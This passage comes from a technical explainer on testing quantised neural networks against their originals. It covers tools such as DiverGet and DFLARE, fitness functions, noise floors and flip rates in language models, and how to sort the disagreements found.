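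The success rate also depends on the time limit. For one quantised network, it fell to 77% with a limit of 15 seconds and 11% with five. When a tool succeeds on every source, the effort it needs may be more informative than its success rate. Tian and colleagues altered between 10% and 50% of the weights in three networks, changing each weight by a tenth of its value. The more weights they altered, the fewer runs DFLARE needed to find a disagreement. The correlations were about −0.97 or stronger, although each is based on only five points.

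Tian and colleagues also applied DFLARE to the original and quantised versions of a speech recogniser, by stretching or shifting recordings or changing their pitch and volume. It needed between six and eight runs on average to make the two versions produce different sentences. In one case a single word changed from "assumed" to "summed". A test that compares whole sentences is easier to fail than one that compares single labels, because a difference in any word counts as a failure.

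### DiverGet step by step

DiverGet (2022), the tool by Haj Yahmed and colleagues for hyperspectral images, also searches for settings. Its *transformation vector* contains an on/off switch for each distortion, the distortion's settings, and the coordinates of the pixels it affects. For rotation, the entries are the switch, the central pixel and the angle. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Create a population of random vectors.
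2. Apply every vector to the source input.
3. Run both networks on the results and calculate each vector's fitness.
4. Exclude any follow-up input with a peak signal-to-noise ratio below 20 dB.
5. Compare the two labels for each remaining input, and store the vector wherever they differ.
6. Use the fitness values to produce the next population.
7. Repeat until the search reaches its limit, or until neither the fitness nor the number of stored failures changes.

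Because the aim is to collect disagreements, DiverGet records every failure it finds during the search, whereas an ordinary optimiser would return only the best vector. Storing vectors takes less space than storing images, and the tester can recreate any image from its source and its vector. The stored vectors also make it easy to count which distortions, or combinations of them, appear most often among the failures.

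Step 6 can use either of two methods. In *particle swarm optimisation*, every vector moves in each round, partly towards the best position it has found and partly towards the best position any vector has found. A *genetic algorithm* selects the fittest vectors, mixes their entries and alters some at random. It concentrates more on a few good candidates than particle swarm optimisation does.

DiverGet can also score a vector on a batch of source inputs and average the results. This takes less computation per source, but a distortion that works well on average may miss the weak points of a particular image.

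### What the fitness functions reward

DiverGet's main fitness function measures how far apart the two networks' probabilities are. If Q_i and R_i are the probabilities that the original and the quantised network give to class i, and M_i is their average, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is

J = ½ Σ Q_i ln(Q_i / M_i) + ½ Σ R_i ln(R_i / M_i).

The divergence is 0 when the networks give identical probabilities. Haj Yahmed and colleagues state an upper bound of 1, but with natural logarithms the maximum is ln 2, about 0.693. If one network is certain of "ambulance" and the other of "van", the average for each class is 0.5, and each of the two sums equals ln 2. The bound of 1 is correct for base-2 logarithms. The error doesn't affect the search, because changing the base multiplies every value by the same number.

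A more practical problem is that a large divergence doesn't always mean different labels. The first row below is the brightened photograph of the ambulance:

| Original (ambulance, van, bus) | Quantised | J | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47, 0.39, 0.14 | 0.40, 0.44, 0.16 | 0.0025 | differ |
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.098 | agree |

The second row is an invented image for which both networks still predict "ambulance". Its fitness is about 40 times higher, so the search would rank it above an actual disagreement. DiverGet would still store the disagreement in step 5, but it might not explore the area around it. Haj Yahmed and colleagues suggest alternatives, including one based on the gap between the original's two highest probabilities. That gap is a more direct way to find inputs whose labels a small rounding error could change.

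The other built-in fitness function compares the networks' neurons. It takes the range of values that each neuron had during training, divides it into sections, and notes which section the neuron falls into for a given input. The set of all these sections is the network's *signature* for that input. If A and B are the two networks' signatures, the standard measure of their overlap is the *Jaccard similarity*,

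|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|),

where |A ∩ B| is the number of sections they share. The fitness is the negative of this, so it rises as the signatures become less alike.

DiverGet's published similarity formula has a plus sign in the denominator where the standard one has a minus. If each signature has 100 sections and all match, the standard formula gives 100/100 = 1 and the published one gives 100/300, or about 0.33. With 80 matches, the values are about 0.67 and 0.29. Both formulas rank inputs in the same order because both increase with the ratio of |A ∩ B| to |A| + |B|. A search that uses only the ranking would make the same choices with either, but a tester who wants to report the similarity itself needs the minus sign.

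Haj Yahmed and colleagues introduced the second function because a search that rewards only divergence may keep finding variations on the same failure. It spread the vectors out slightly more, with an average distance of 602 between them compared with 572. But a smaller share of the generated inputs caused disagreements, only 12% to 54% of the share achieved with the Jensen–Shannon function, depending on the dataset and quantisation method.

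### Three rates, and the comparison with DiffChaser

Haj Yahmed and colleagues report three rates, each of which can be high when another is low:

- The *divergence rate* is the share of all generated follow-up inputs that are difference-inducing.
- The *success rate* is the share of source inputs for which the search found at least one difference-inducing follow-up input.
- The *validation rate*, as before, is the share that pass the 20 dB check.

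Suppose a tester makes 250 follow-up inputs from each of 100 sources and finds 500 disagreements. The divergence rate is 2%. The success rate is also 2% if all 500 come from two sources, but it is 100% if each source produces five.

The success rate also rises with the number of attempts, so readers can learn very little about the network from a success rate reported without that number. If each follow-up input has an independent probability q of causing a disagreement, the chance of finding at least one in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1%, this chance is 22% for 25 attempts and 92% for 250.

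Haj Yahmed and colleagues gave DiverGet and DiffChaser the same budget, a population of 10 and 25 rounds, and averaged the results over two networks, two datasets and two quantisation methods:

| Tool | Divergence rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DiffChaser | 2.78% | 11.25% |
| DiverGet, particle swarm | 14.59% | 40.98% |
| DiverGet, genetic algorithm | 20.40% | 27.27% |

They describe DiverGet's success rate as four times higher on average, but from these averages it is 3.6 times higher with particle swarm and 2.4 times higher with the genetic algorithm. Particle swarm found failures from more sources, while the genetic algorithm found more failures overall, which suggests that the genetic algorithm kept returning to the sources where it had already succeeded.

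The tools differed in more than their search method. DiffChaser adds only noise, while DiverGet can use all its distortions, and the two limit the size of a change in different ways. Haj Yahmed and colleagues also had to adapt DiffChaser to hyperspectral images and change it so that it didn't stop at the first disagreement. Their comparison is fair for the two complete tools on one kind of image, but it can't establish which search method is better.

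In a smaller test they let both tools stop at the first disagreement and measured the time in seconds:

| Network | Tool | All sources | Successful sources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSRN | DiffChaser | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| SSRN | DiverGet, particle swarm | 36.1 | 26.4 |
| SSRN | DiverGet, genetic algorithm | 65.6 | 39.0 |
| HybridSN | DiffChaser | 13.5 | 5.4 |
| HybridSN | DiverGet, particle swarm | 7.0 | 5.4 |
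| HybridSN | DiverGet, genetic algorithm | 10.9 | 5.4 |

DiffChaser was much faster on SSRN, the network with more layers. On HybridSN it was slower on average because of the time it spent on sources where it found nothing. On the sources where the tools succeeded, all three took the same time. A tester who needs only one counterexample might prefer DiffChaser for a network like SSRN, despite its lower success rate.

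There is no direct comparison between DiverGet and DFLARE. Tian and colleagues left DiverGet out of their experiments because the tool was unavailable. The results of the two separate studies can't substitute for a direct comparison, because DiffChaser, the baseline in both, succeeded on 96% of the small images in one study and 11% of the hyperspectral images in the other.

### Does the search beat random sampling?

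Haj Yahmed and colleagues also compared DiverGet with random sampling from the same distortions. This is a better test of the search because only the way of choosing the settings differs. In the case most favourable to random sampling, its median divergence rate was 1.07%, compared with 24.05% for DiverGet.

However, only 3% to 4% of the random inputs passed the 20 dB check, compared with about 70% of DiverGet's. An invalid input cannot count as a disagreement but still counts in the denominator. Dividing the divergence rate by the validation rate gives a rough estimate of how often the networks disagreed on the *valid* inputs:

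| Network, dataset, quantisation | All inputs: random | All inputs: search | Ratio | Valid inputs: random | Valid inputs: search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRN, Pavia, post-training | 1.07% | 24.05% | 22 | 29% | 32% | 1.1 |
| SSRN, Pavia, quantisation-aware | 0.48% | 15.68% | 33 | 12% | 22% | 1.8 |
| SSRN, Salinas, post-training | 0.03% | 5.05% | 170 | 0.9% | 7% | 8 |
| SSRN, Salinas, quantisation-aware | 0.33% | 18.27% | 55 | 10% | 26% | 2.7 |
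| HybridSN, Pavia, post-training | 0.08% | 8.43% | 105 | 2% | 12% | 6 |
| HybridSN, Pavia, quantisation-aware | 0.43% | 10.92% | 25 | 11% | 16% | 1.4 |
| HybridSN, Salinas, post-training | 0.02% | 3.07% | 150 | 0.7% | 5% | 7 |
| HybridSN, Salinas, quantisation-aware | 0.25% | 9.96% | 40 | 9% | 15% | 1.7 |

(Pavia is an image of a university campus and its surroundings, and Salinas one of farmland.)

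The advantage shrinks from 22–170 times to 1.1–8 times. These are ratios of medians, which can differ from the median of the ratios, and the ratios of the smallest rates are very approximate because those rates are heavily rounded. But the pattern holds in all eight rows. Most of DiverGet's advantage came from producing inputs that passed the filter, and a smaller part from finding valid inputs that make the networks disagree. The search still helped most where disagreements were rarest and a tester most needs help.

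From 250 attempts on the first combination, random sampling leaves about 9 valid inputs and DiverGet about 190, so random sampling would need roughly 5,000 attempts to match DiverGet. This gap matters less if the tester filters random inputs before running the networks, because checking the signal-to-noise ratio takes only a little arithmetic per pixel, while running two networks takes far more. Narrowing the ranges until most draws are valid would also recover much of the difference with little computation. Evaluations of a search method should therefore compare it with random sampling improved in these ways.

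It is also unclear how DiverGet produced so many valid inputs. In the published algorithm, the fitness covers every input, valid or not, and the next population depends only on the fitness, so passing the check does not improve a vector's chance of being selected. The software may apply the limit elsewhere, and if so, that detail could affect the result more than the choice of fitness function.

The transformations themselves may have contributed more to the disagreements than the search did. For SSRN on Pavia with post-training quantisation, the two networks disagreed on 136 untransformed inputs, or 0.4% if these came from the full test set of 34,214. They disagreed on about 29% of valid inputs with random distortions, and the search raised this only to 32%.

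Haj Yahmed and colleagues interpret the divergence rate as an estimate of how often a quantised network will diverge under natural distortions. This interpretation is hard to defend when the inputs come from a search, because the search generates more of the inputs that make the networks disagree. Random sampling can support such an estimate if its settings match the conditions in which the network will be used. Search is better suited to finding failures for someone to examine.

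### Neuron coverage as a guide

Several of these tools assume that activating more of a network's neurons will expose more faults, as running more lines of code does in an ordinary program. The simplest measure, *neuron coverage*, is the share of neurons that at least one test input has activated. Odena and Goodfellow rejected it for TensorFuzz because it is too easy to satisfy. They cite earlier work in which 25 randomly chosen digits activated nearly all of a classifier's neurons, so the measure could no longer distinguish one new input from another.

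In DeepHunter's experiments, searches guided by neuron coverage found the fewest disagreements on all seven networks with weights cut to 16 bits. They found none on one of these networks, ResNet-20, where the search stalled after 24 batches because no new image increased the coverage. Finer measures, such as those that count neuron outputs outside the range seen in training, did better. But Xie and colleagues compared the six measures only with each other, so their experiment doesn't show that any of them beats an unguided search.

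In Ben Braiek and Khomh's results, high coverage did not necessarily mean many failures. On the 50 digits, the bat algorithm reached the highest coverage of the seven methods but found less than a third as many wrong labels as cuckoo search. When they doubled the number of digits to 100, cuckoo search's coverage rose only from 94.7% to 96.1%, while the number of wrong labels it found more than doubled, from 1,567 to 3,499.

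The most recent evidence is also mixed. Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics*, studied these measures for testing without correct labels, the usual situation for follow-up assertions. They concluded that some of the measures are useful for judging how comprehensive a test set is, but are not robust enough.

Tian and colleagues point out that software for running compressed networks, such as TensorFlow Lite, usually returns only the final output and not the activations, so a tester may be unable to measure neuron coverage on the quantised network. DFLARE's novelty term avoids this problem by tracking new combinations of output probabilities. Odena and Goodfellow also often got good results by tracking only the scores or the layer just before them. Outputs are therefore an easier starting point for a tester who wants variety in the search.

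## Running the comparison on language models

An image classifier returns one label per picture, but a language model produces its output one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model takes a text and gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of 200 tokens is therefore 200 classifications in a row, and a tester has to decide which of them to compare.

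For a multiple-choice question, the simplest output to compare is the *answer letter*. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the tester compares only the scores of the tokens A, B, C and D. The model then works like a classifier with four labels, so the assertions for image networks apply without changes. For free text, the tester can compare the *next token* at each position or the *whole reply*.

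The result also depends on how the software picks tokens. *Greedy decoding* always takes the token with the highest score. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, note that most open models come with recommended sampling settings, under which even an unquantised model's results vary by about 1% from run to run. An assertion that compares single outputs therefore needs greedy decoding.

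Even with greedy decoding, requiring identical replies is too strict. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) ran six models on the same prompts and hardware in BF16 and FP16, two 16-bit number formats that balance range and precision differently. Depending on the model and benchmark, 49% to 100% of the prompts got different replies. Often a single changed token caused the rest of the reply to diverge.

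Simple arithmetic makes such high figures less surprising. If two copies of a model choose different tokens at 1% of positions, and these positions are independent, the chance that both produce the same 200-token reply is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

### Giving both models the same preceding tokens

Suppose a tester asks the original model and its quantised copy for the capital of Australia. The original replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the copy replies "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The replies differ at all six word positions, but the models disagreed only on the first word. After that, they were continuing different texts, so the comparison no longer meets the basic condition of the pair check, that both networks receive the same input.

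*Teacher forcing* restores that condition. The original writes a reply, and the tester then feeds both models the prompt and the original's reply up to each position and compares their choices for the next token:

```
reply = greedy_reply(original, follow_up)
flips = 0
for t in range(len(reply)):
    context = follow_up + reply[:t]
    if top_token(original, context) != top_token(quantised, context):
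        flips += 1
flip_rate = flips / len(reply)
```

In the Australian example, the quantised model would differ from the original at the first position and then have to continue from "The". If it went on to choose "capital", "of" and so on, the *flip rate* (the share of decisions that differ between the two models) would be one in six instead of six in six. In practice, one run over the full text gives a model's scores for every position, so the loop takes little computation.

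The code scores the reply with the original model again instead of reusing the scores from generation, because they can differ slightly when the model processes the whole reply at once rather than generating it token by token. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one scores highest.

Teacher forcing measures how many decisions changed along the original's path, but not how a changed decision would have affected the rest of the reply. On a maths problem, one different word may lead to the same answer by another route or to a wrong answer, so the tester should also let both models write freely and compare their final answers.

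### From changed probabilities to changed decisions

Reports on compressed models often give a *divergence*, a measure of how far the probabilities have moved, instead of a flip rate. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested how well divergence predicts the flip rate in 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Seven of the nine kinds of alteration are forms of quantisation or pruning, and the other two are removing whole layers and adding random noise to the weights. All comparisons in the main study use teacher forcing on unchanged maths problems, exam questions and Wikipedia text.

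The best predictor was *total variation*. If p_v is the probability that the original gives to token v, and q_v the probability that the copy gives it, then at one position

TV = ½ Σ |p_v − q_v|.

This is the amount of probability that has to move between tokens to turn one set of probabilities into the other. The more common measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL = Σ p_v ln(p_v / q_v).

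An invented vocabulary of three tokens shows how they behave:

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Perth | TV | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | | |
| Milder quantisation | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.0032 |
| Harsher quantisation | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.0130 |

The harsher copy moves 8 percentage points of probability away from "Canberra", and its first choice becomes "Sydney". Felicio proves that the first choice can change only if total variation is at least half the gap between the original's two highest probabilities. Here the gap is 0.10, so total variation must be at least 0.05 for the first choice to change, and the milder copy's is below that.

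At a single position the decision either flips or doesn't, so total variation can predict the flip rate only on average. Across the 802 copies, the median ratio of flip rate to average total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. If the average total variation is 0.03, a reader can expect about 3% of the tokens to change.

A simplified case explains why the ratio is close to 1. Suppose only two tokens compete, and positions are spread evenly over the possible gaps between their scores, with ρ positions per unit of gap. Quantisation shifts every gap by a small amount d, half the time towards a tie. The decision flips where the gap was smaller than d and the shift went towards the tie, which happens at ρd/2 positions.

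Total variation, by contrast, adds up over every position. The leading token's probability rises from 0.5 when the gap is zero to nearly 1 when it is large, and a shift of d changes it by d times the slope of that curve. The slopes over all gaps add up to the full rise of 0.5, so total variation also sums to ρd/2. In real text, large gaps are rarer than in this calculation, which raises the ratio, but tokens outside the top two account for some of the change, which lowers it. Felicio found that these effects largely cancel.

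### Why KL converts less reliably

In the three-token example, doubling the total variation from 0.04 to 0.08 quadrupled KL. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the total variation, so estimating flips requires taking its square root. But reports give KL averaged over all tokens, and the square root of that average depends on how unevenly the change is spread across them.

Suppose two texts have 100 tokens each. In the first, quantisation changes every position as the milder copy did. In the second, it changes 25 positions as the harsher copy did and leaves the other 75 alone. The average KL is almost the same, at 0.0032 in the first text and 0.0033 in the second. But the average total variation is 0.04 in the first and 0.02 in the second, so the first should have about twice as many flips.

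The same thing happens in Felicio's data. In solutions to maths problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, so a given KL means fewer flips than in ordinary text. The ratio of flips to the square root of KL varied about fourfold across models and texts. Felicio then compared pairs of copies from different models and texts whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. The copy with more flips had the lower KL in 11% of these pairs, and the lower total variation in 1%. When both copies came from the same model and text, the one with more flips had the lower KL in only 0.2% of cases, so KL is a fair guide for choosing between two quantised copies in the same report.

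Felicio registered some predictions before collecting new data, and some failed. On Python code, the ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for eight models from the main study. But of the three models new to the study, Mistral-Nemo had a median ratio of 0.91 on code, and another had a median just under the registered minimum. FP8, an 8-bit format, produced invalid scores in 10 of 12 runs, so the relation remains untested for that format. An error of 10% is small for someone reading a published figure, but anyone who can run both models is better off counting the flips directly.

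A flip rate also doesn't measure harm. Two methods of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, gave nearly the same flip rate on maths problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### When the probabilities move but the answer stays

Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested the relation on Laya, a much smaller kind of model called a *decision encoder*. Laya has 421 million parameters. It reads a text, a question and a list of named options, and returns a probability for each option in one step. On questions like those in its training data, rounding the weights gave a median of 0.92 flips per unit of total variation, close to Felicio's result.

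When the researchers deleted layers instead, the ratio fell to 0.07. Deleting the top seven of the model's 28 layers cut its average confidence from 92% to 35% and produced an average total variation of 0.57. But only 1.0% of the decisions changed, because the deletion flattened the probabilities without reordering them. Predictions based on total variation would have been more than fifty times too high. A tester can therefore rely on the conversion for rounding but should recheck it for any compression that removes parts of the model.

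The relation also weakened on 800 exam-style questions unlike anything in Laya's training data, but in the opposite direction, with rounding giving 1.83 flips per unit of total variation. Laya performed close to chance on these questions. The gap between its two leading options was under 1 on 59% of them, compared with 4% of the familiar questions. Khan and Tiwari suggest that these near-ties explain the higher ratio, though they did not test this separately.

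The flip rates rose too, with rounding to 4 bits changing 4.3% of the decisions on familiar questions and 21.4% on unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar questions were new questions rather than follow-up inputs, but harder follow-up inputs could have a similar effect. Of the 171 decisions that changed, 52 went from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right, so accuracy hardly changed.

### The noise floor

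A tester who finds that 1% of the answers changed after quantisation needs to know how many would have changed without it. A model can give different answers in two identical runs, even with greedy decoding, and how often this happens is the *noise floor* of the comparison.

One cause is exact ties. BF16 keeps only about eight significant binary digits, so scores between 16 and 32 are rounded to the nearest 0.125. If the top two tokens score 20.05 and 19.97, both scores become 20.0 and the tokens tie. Felicio found such ties at 0.15% to 6.21% of positions, with a median of 1.16%. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* notes that some models may pick randomly between tied tokens even when the *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. Even if the software has a fixed rule for ties, a tiny change in either score can change which token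 is chosen.

Computing the last layer in 32-bit arithmetic removes most of these ties, and Felicio used this method for every analysis of margins. Du and Khan recomputed that layer in 32 bits only when the top two scores were close. This raised the share of identical BF16 and FP16 replies by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of graphics processor and 12 to 21 on two others. The benefit disappeared when the software handled eight or more prompts at once, because with that many prompts most of the error came from earlier layers.

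The number of prompts processed together can affect a model's output because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. A server may split its sums differently depending on how many requests it processes together, so a model's answer can depend on other users' requests. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which identified this as a main reason why language models appear to give inconsistent answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The outputs varied between settings, and 32-bit arithmetic reduced the variation considerably.

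Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured these effects next to those of quantisation. They gave the same 2,400 questions to two decision models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and counted how many answers changed:

| What changed between the two runs | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted llama.cpp, 16-bit model | 0 | 0 |
| Restarted vLLM, 16-bit model | 0 | 4 |
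| Restarted vLLM, 8-bit copy | 5 | 0 |
| Restarted vLLM, 4-bit copy | 20 | 22 |
| Switched to another program, 16-bit model | 6 or 8 | 13 or 16 |
| Eight questions at a time instead of one | 8 | 15 |
| Different code for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| Quantised to 8 bits | 21 or 51 | 25 or 39 |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 139 | 84 or 136 |

(llama.cpp and vLLM are programs for running language models. Where a row gives two numbers, they come from different programs or quantisation formats.)

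Quantising to 4 bits changed far more answers than anything else did. The smallest effect at 8 bits was 21 changed answers. Quantisation probably caused nearly all of them, because they occurred in llama.cpp, where restarting the 16-bit model changed nothing. The 20 answers that changed when the researchers restarted the 4-bit copy are the wrong noise floor here, since each comparison needs one from the same program and, ideally, the same number format.

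Running the original model in one program and the quantised copy in another mixes the effect of quantisation with the effect of changing programs. For the 27B model, switching from the reference program to llama.cpp changed 16 answers, while 8-bit quantisation within llama.cpp changed 25.

All these figures come from unchanged questions on one machine. If a transformation brings more answers close to a tie, the floor should rise too. The tester therefore has to measure the floor on the follow-up inputs by running the original model on them twice, with a restart in between.

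### Shifted options and lower precision on the same questions

*One Model, Two Precisions*, by Khan and Kevin of Intel, compares an invariance test with a quantisation test. They used Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, two small open models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and 8,398 multiple-choice questions from four public collections. They took the option letter with the highest score as each model's answer.

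For the invariance test, they moved every option down one place and the last one to the top. If the options were Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Darwin, the new order is Darwin, Canberra, Sydney and Perth, and the correct letter changes from A to B. The assertion has to compare options rather than letters, so they first mapped the scores back to the original order. A model that prefers the letter A, whichever option it labels, will then fail the test.

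For the quantisation test, they gave the unchanged questions to copies with fewer bits and compared the answers with those of an 8-bit copy:

| Copy | 0.6B: accuracy | 0.6B: answers changed | 1.7B: accuracy | 1.7B: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 49.5% | (reference) | 67.5% | (reference) |
| 6-bit | 49.8% | 15.8% | 67.6% | 9.8% |
| 5-bit | 47.3% | 32.4% | 65.1% | 18.5% |
| 4-bit, groups of 32 weights | 39.6% | 44.0% | 60.8% | 27.8% |
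| 4-bit, groups of 128 weights | 36.8% | 50.6% | not run | not run |
| 3-bit, groups of 128 weights | 24.6% | 74.3% | not run | not run |

(The groups are the sets of weights that share one rounding grid. The 8-, 6- and 5-bit copies used groups of 128.)

The 6-bit copy of the smaller model answered nearly one question in six differently from the original, though its accuracy was slightly higher. At 3 bits, the model's accuracy was near chance, which is about 25% on these questions.

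The 8-bit copy of the smaller model answered 5.0% of the questions, about 420, differently from the 16-bit original, with almost no change in accuracy. Khan and Kevin call this the noise floor of their study, because they measure every other copy against the 8-bit one, which already contains rounding errors. Blagojevich and Sunderland's noise floor instead compares a model with itself. Khan and Kevin's compares models with different weights, so a tester studying the effect of 8-bit quantisation would report the 5.0% as the result. A second run of the 16-bit original would be needed to show how much of it was chance.

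Khan and Kevin then asked which test was better at picking out wrong answers. As Hu and colleagues did for disagreements, they measured how well each warning score ranks wrong answers above right ones, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Warning score | 0.6B | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy's probabilities | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Low probability for the same answer from the 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.766 |
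| Low probability for the same answer after shifting the options | 0.732 | 0.809 |

*Entropy* measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the options. It requires no extra model runs because the model has already computed those probabilities. The 6-bit copy added almost nothing to entropy. Shifting the options was clearly better, improving on entropy by 0.049 for the smaller model (95% interval 0.031 to 0.067).

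These scores use probabilities, but a plain assertion that the chosen option stays the same after the shift was also informative. It scored 0.657 for the smaller model. Because the assertion gives only a yes-or-no signal, this means violations were about 31 percentage points more common among wrong answers than among right ones.

The lower-precision copy adds little because it mostly disagrees where the 8-bit copy already had low confidence, as the margin explanation predicts. The rank correlation between its warning score and entropy was 0.83, compared with 0.47 for the shifted options. Random noise of the same size as the 4-bit rounding errors detected wrong answers about as well as the rounding did, so the effect wasn't specific to quantisation. On a question about a characteristic of a developed country, the 8-bit and 6-bit copies gave the same wrong option probabilities of 0.97 and 0.96.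 After the shift, the 8-bit copy gave that option only 0.29, so the invariance test could catch an error that the two precisions shared.

As with the shared errors of image classifiers, agreement between the two copies is poor evidence that an answer is right.

The study has considerable limits. Both models are small and come from the same family, and the smaller one answered only 42% of the questions in one collection correctly. Khan and Kevin simulated quantisation by simple rounding, which loses more accuracy than common methods such as GPTQ and AWQ at the same number of bits. Their 4-bit copy of the smaller model changed half of its answers, while Blagojevich and Sunderland's 4-bit copies of larger, specialised models changed 3.5% to 5.8%. The direction of the results may carry over to larger models, but the flip rates almost certainly don't.

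### Which studies transform the inputs

Much of the recent evidence on quantised language models comes from unchanged inputs, and many metamorphic tests involve only one model:

| Study | Transforms inputs? | Compares an original with quantised copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Felicio | no | yes |
| Helcig and colleagues | no | yes |
| Khan and Tiwari | no | yes |
| Blagojevich and Sunderland | no | yes |
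| *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* | yes | no |
| *One Model, Two Precisions* | yes, for the 8-bit copy | yes, on unchanged questions |

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) also belongs with the comparisons on unchanged inputs. It measures how much a model's correct answers overlap with those of its quantised copies. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) tests one model at a time and counts a failure when a rewrite changes the predicted label, which is the usual invariance check. One of its transformations removes or weakens the word that most influenced the prediction. This is risky for an invariance test because it can change the correct label. In "The flight was dreadful", the most influential word is probably "dreadful", and without it the review may no longer be negative.

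Two studies do both by running the original model and its quantised copies on transformed prompts. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) compares LLaMA-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, to five quantised models. It inserts emoji, slang such as "lol" and "IMO", and extra words that another language model considers likely in context. The quantised models performed about as well as the original on these prompts, and their confidence could be a more reliable guide to whether they were right. Emoji and slang are close to what people type, but an inserted word can easily change the meaning even if it fits the context, as when "The film was good" becomes "The film was hardly good".

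*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) tests models that write code, before and after quantisation. It changes random letters in the prompt to capitals, replaces words with synonyms from a dictionary database, or paraphrases the whole prompt. In coding prompts, the synonyms need the most checking, because a dictionary may offer "twine" for "string", which in programming means a sequence of characters. Even capital letters can change the task if the prompt specifies the exact text that a program should print.

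Both studies measure how well each model handles the changes, which is closer to comparing separate violation rates than to checking whether the two models agree on each follow-up input. Khan and Kevin's design needs only one more run for a pair check on follow-up inputs, in which a lower-precision copy answers the questions with shifted options. Each question would then have four answers, one from each copy on the original options and one from each on the shifted options, which is enough to count the new disagreements that the shift produced.

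## Sorting failures and deciding whether to accept the quantised network

A tester who runs the pair check on a few thousand follow-up inputs ends up with a list of failures that have different causes. Some come from quantisation, but others come from random variation between runs, a bad transformation or a mistake by the original network. Four checks, in this order, separate them:

1. Run both networks again on the saved follow-up input.
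2. Check that the follow-up input is valid.
3. Check whether the networks agree on the source input.
4. Compare both labels with y, the source's correct label, to find which network is wrong.

The rerun comes first because it needs no human judgement. The tester should restart the software before rerunning, but keep the same program, number format and batch size. If either label changes, the failure counts as part of the noise floor. The tester should still report it, because a device that gives the same photograph two different labels is a problem for its users whatever the cause.

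The second check requires a person to look at the input, as in the audit of transformations. If there are thousands of failures, a random sample is enough. Grouping the failures by source and transformation first helps, because fifty small rotations of one photograph usually fail for the same reason. An invalid input calls for a narrower range of transformation, not a change to either network. The tester also has to remove invalid inputs from the passes, using the rate from the audit to estimate how many there are, or the failure rate will be too low.

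A tester who kept only the sources that both networks label correctly can skip the third check. Otherwise, if the networks disagree on the source, the transformation did not cause the disagreement. The tester should look for the cause in the conversion, starting with the calibration sample and how each device prepares its inputs.

Suppose a tester sorts 200 failures like this (the numbers are invented):

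| Outcome | Failures | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A label changes on the rerun | 8 | Count it with the noise floor |
| The follow-up input is invalid | 46 | Narrow the range and generate new inputs |
| The networks disagree on the source | 26 | Check the conversion on ordinary data |
| Original right, quantised wrong | 84 | Count a new error against the quantised network |
| Original wrong, quantised right | 21 | Record a correction, and a weakness in the original |
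| Both wrong, with different labels | 15 | Make the original more robust, then quantise again |

Only 84 of the 200 failures are new errors on transformed inputs. If the original network's margin on T(x) was narrow, storing the weights with more bits should help. If the margin was wide, the tester should check the conversion first.

### Equal accuracy and correctness agreement

These steps are still useful when the two networks have the same accuracy, because the networks may get different inputs right. *The Illusion of Equivalency* measures the overlap with *correctness agreement*, the share of inputs that both the original and the quantised copy get right.

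Suppose both score 60% on 100 questions. If they get the same 60 right, correctness agreement is 60%. The overlap is smallest when the copy gets right all 40 questions that the original missed, so that only 20 of its 60 correct answers match the original's. Correctness agreement is then 20%, and 80 of the 100 answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, with no change in accuracy. In general, if the accuracies are A_o and A_q,

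max(0, A_o + A_q − 1) ≤ correctness agreement ≤ min(A_o, A_q).

The paper reports correctness agreement for four language models, which the researchers quantised with llama.cpp. These are the results on ARC, a set of school science questions:

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original | 74.1% | 59.4% | 80.8% | 81.1% |
| Correctness agreement, 8-bit | 57.3% | 51.0% | 67.8% | 62.0% |
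| 6-bit | 56.9% | 51.1% | 68.2% | 62.4% |
| 5-bit | 57.1% | 50.9% | 67.9% | 62.5% |
| 4-bit | 57.3% | 50.2% | 68.0% | 61.9% |
| 3-bit | 55.2% | 50.9% | 66.7% | 61.8% |
| 2-bit | 50.2% | 47.5% | 65.3% | 59.3% |

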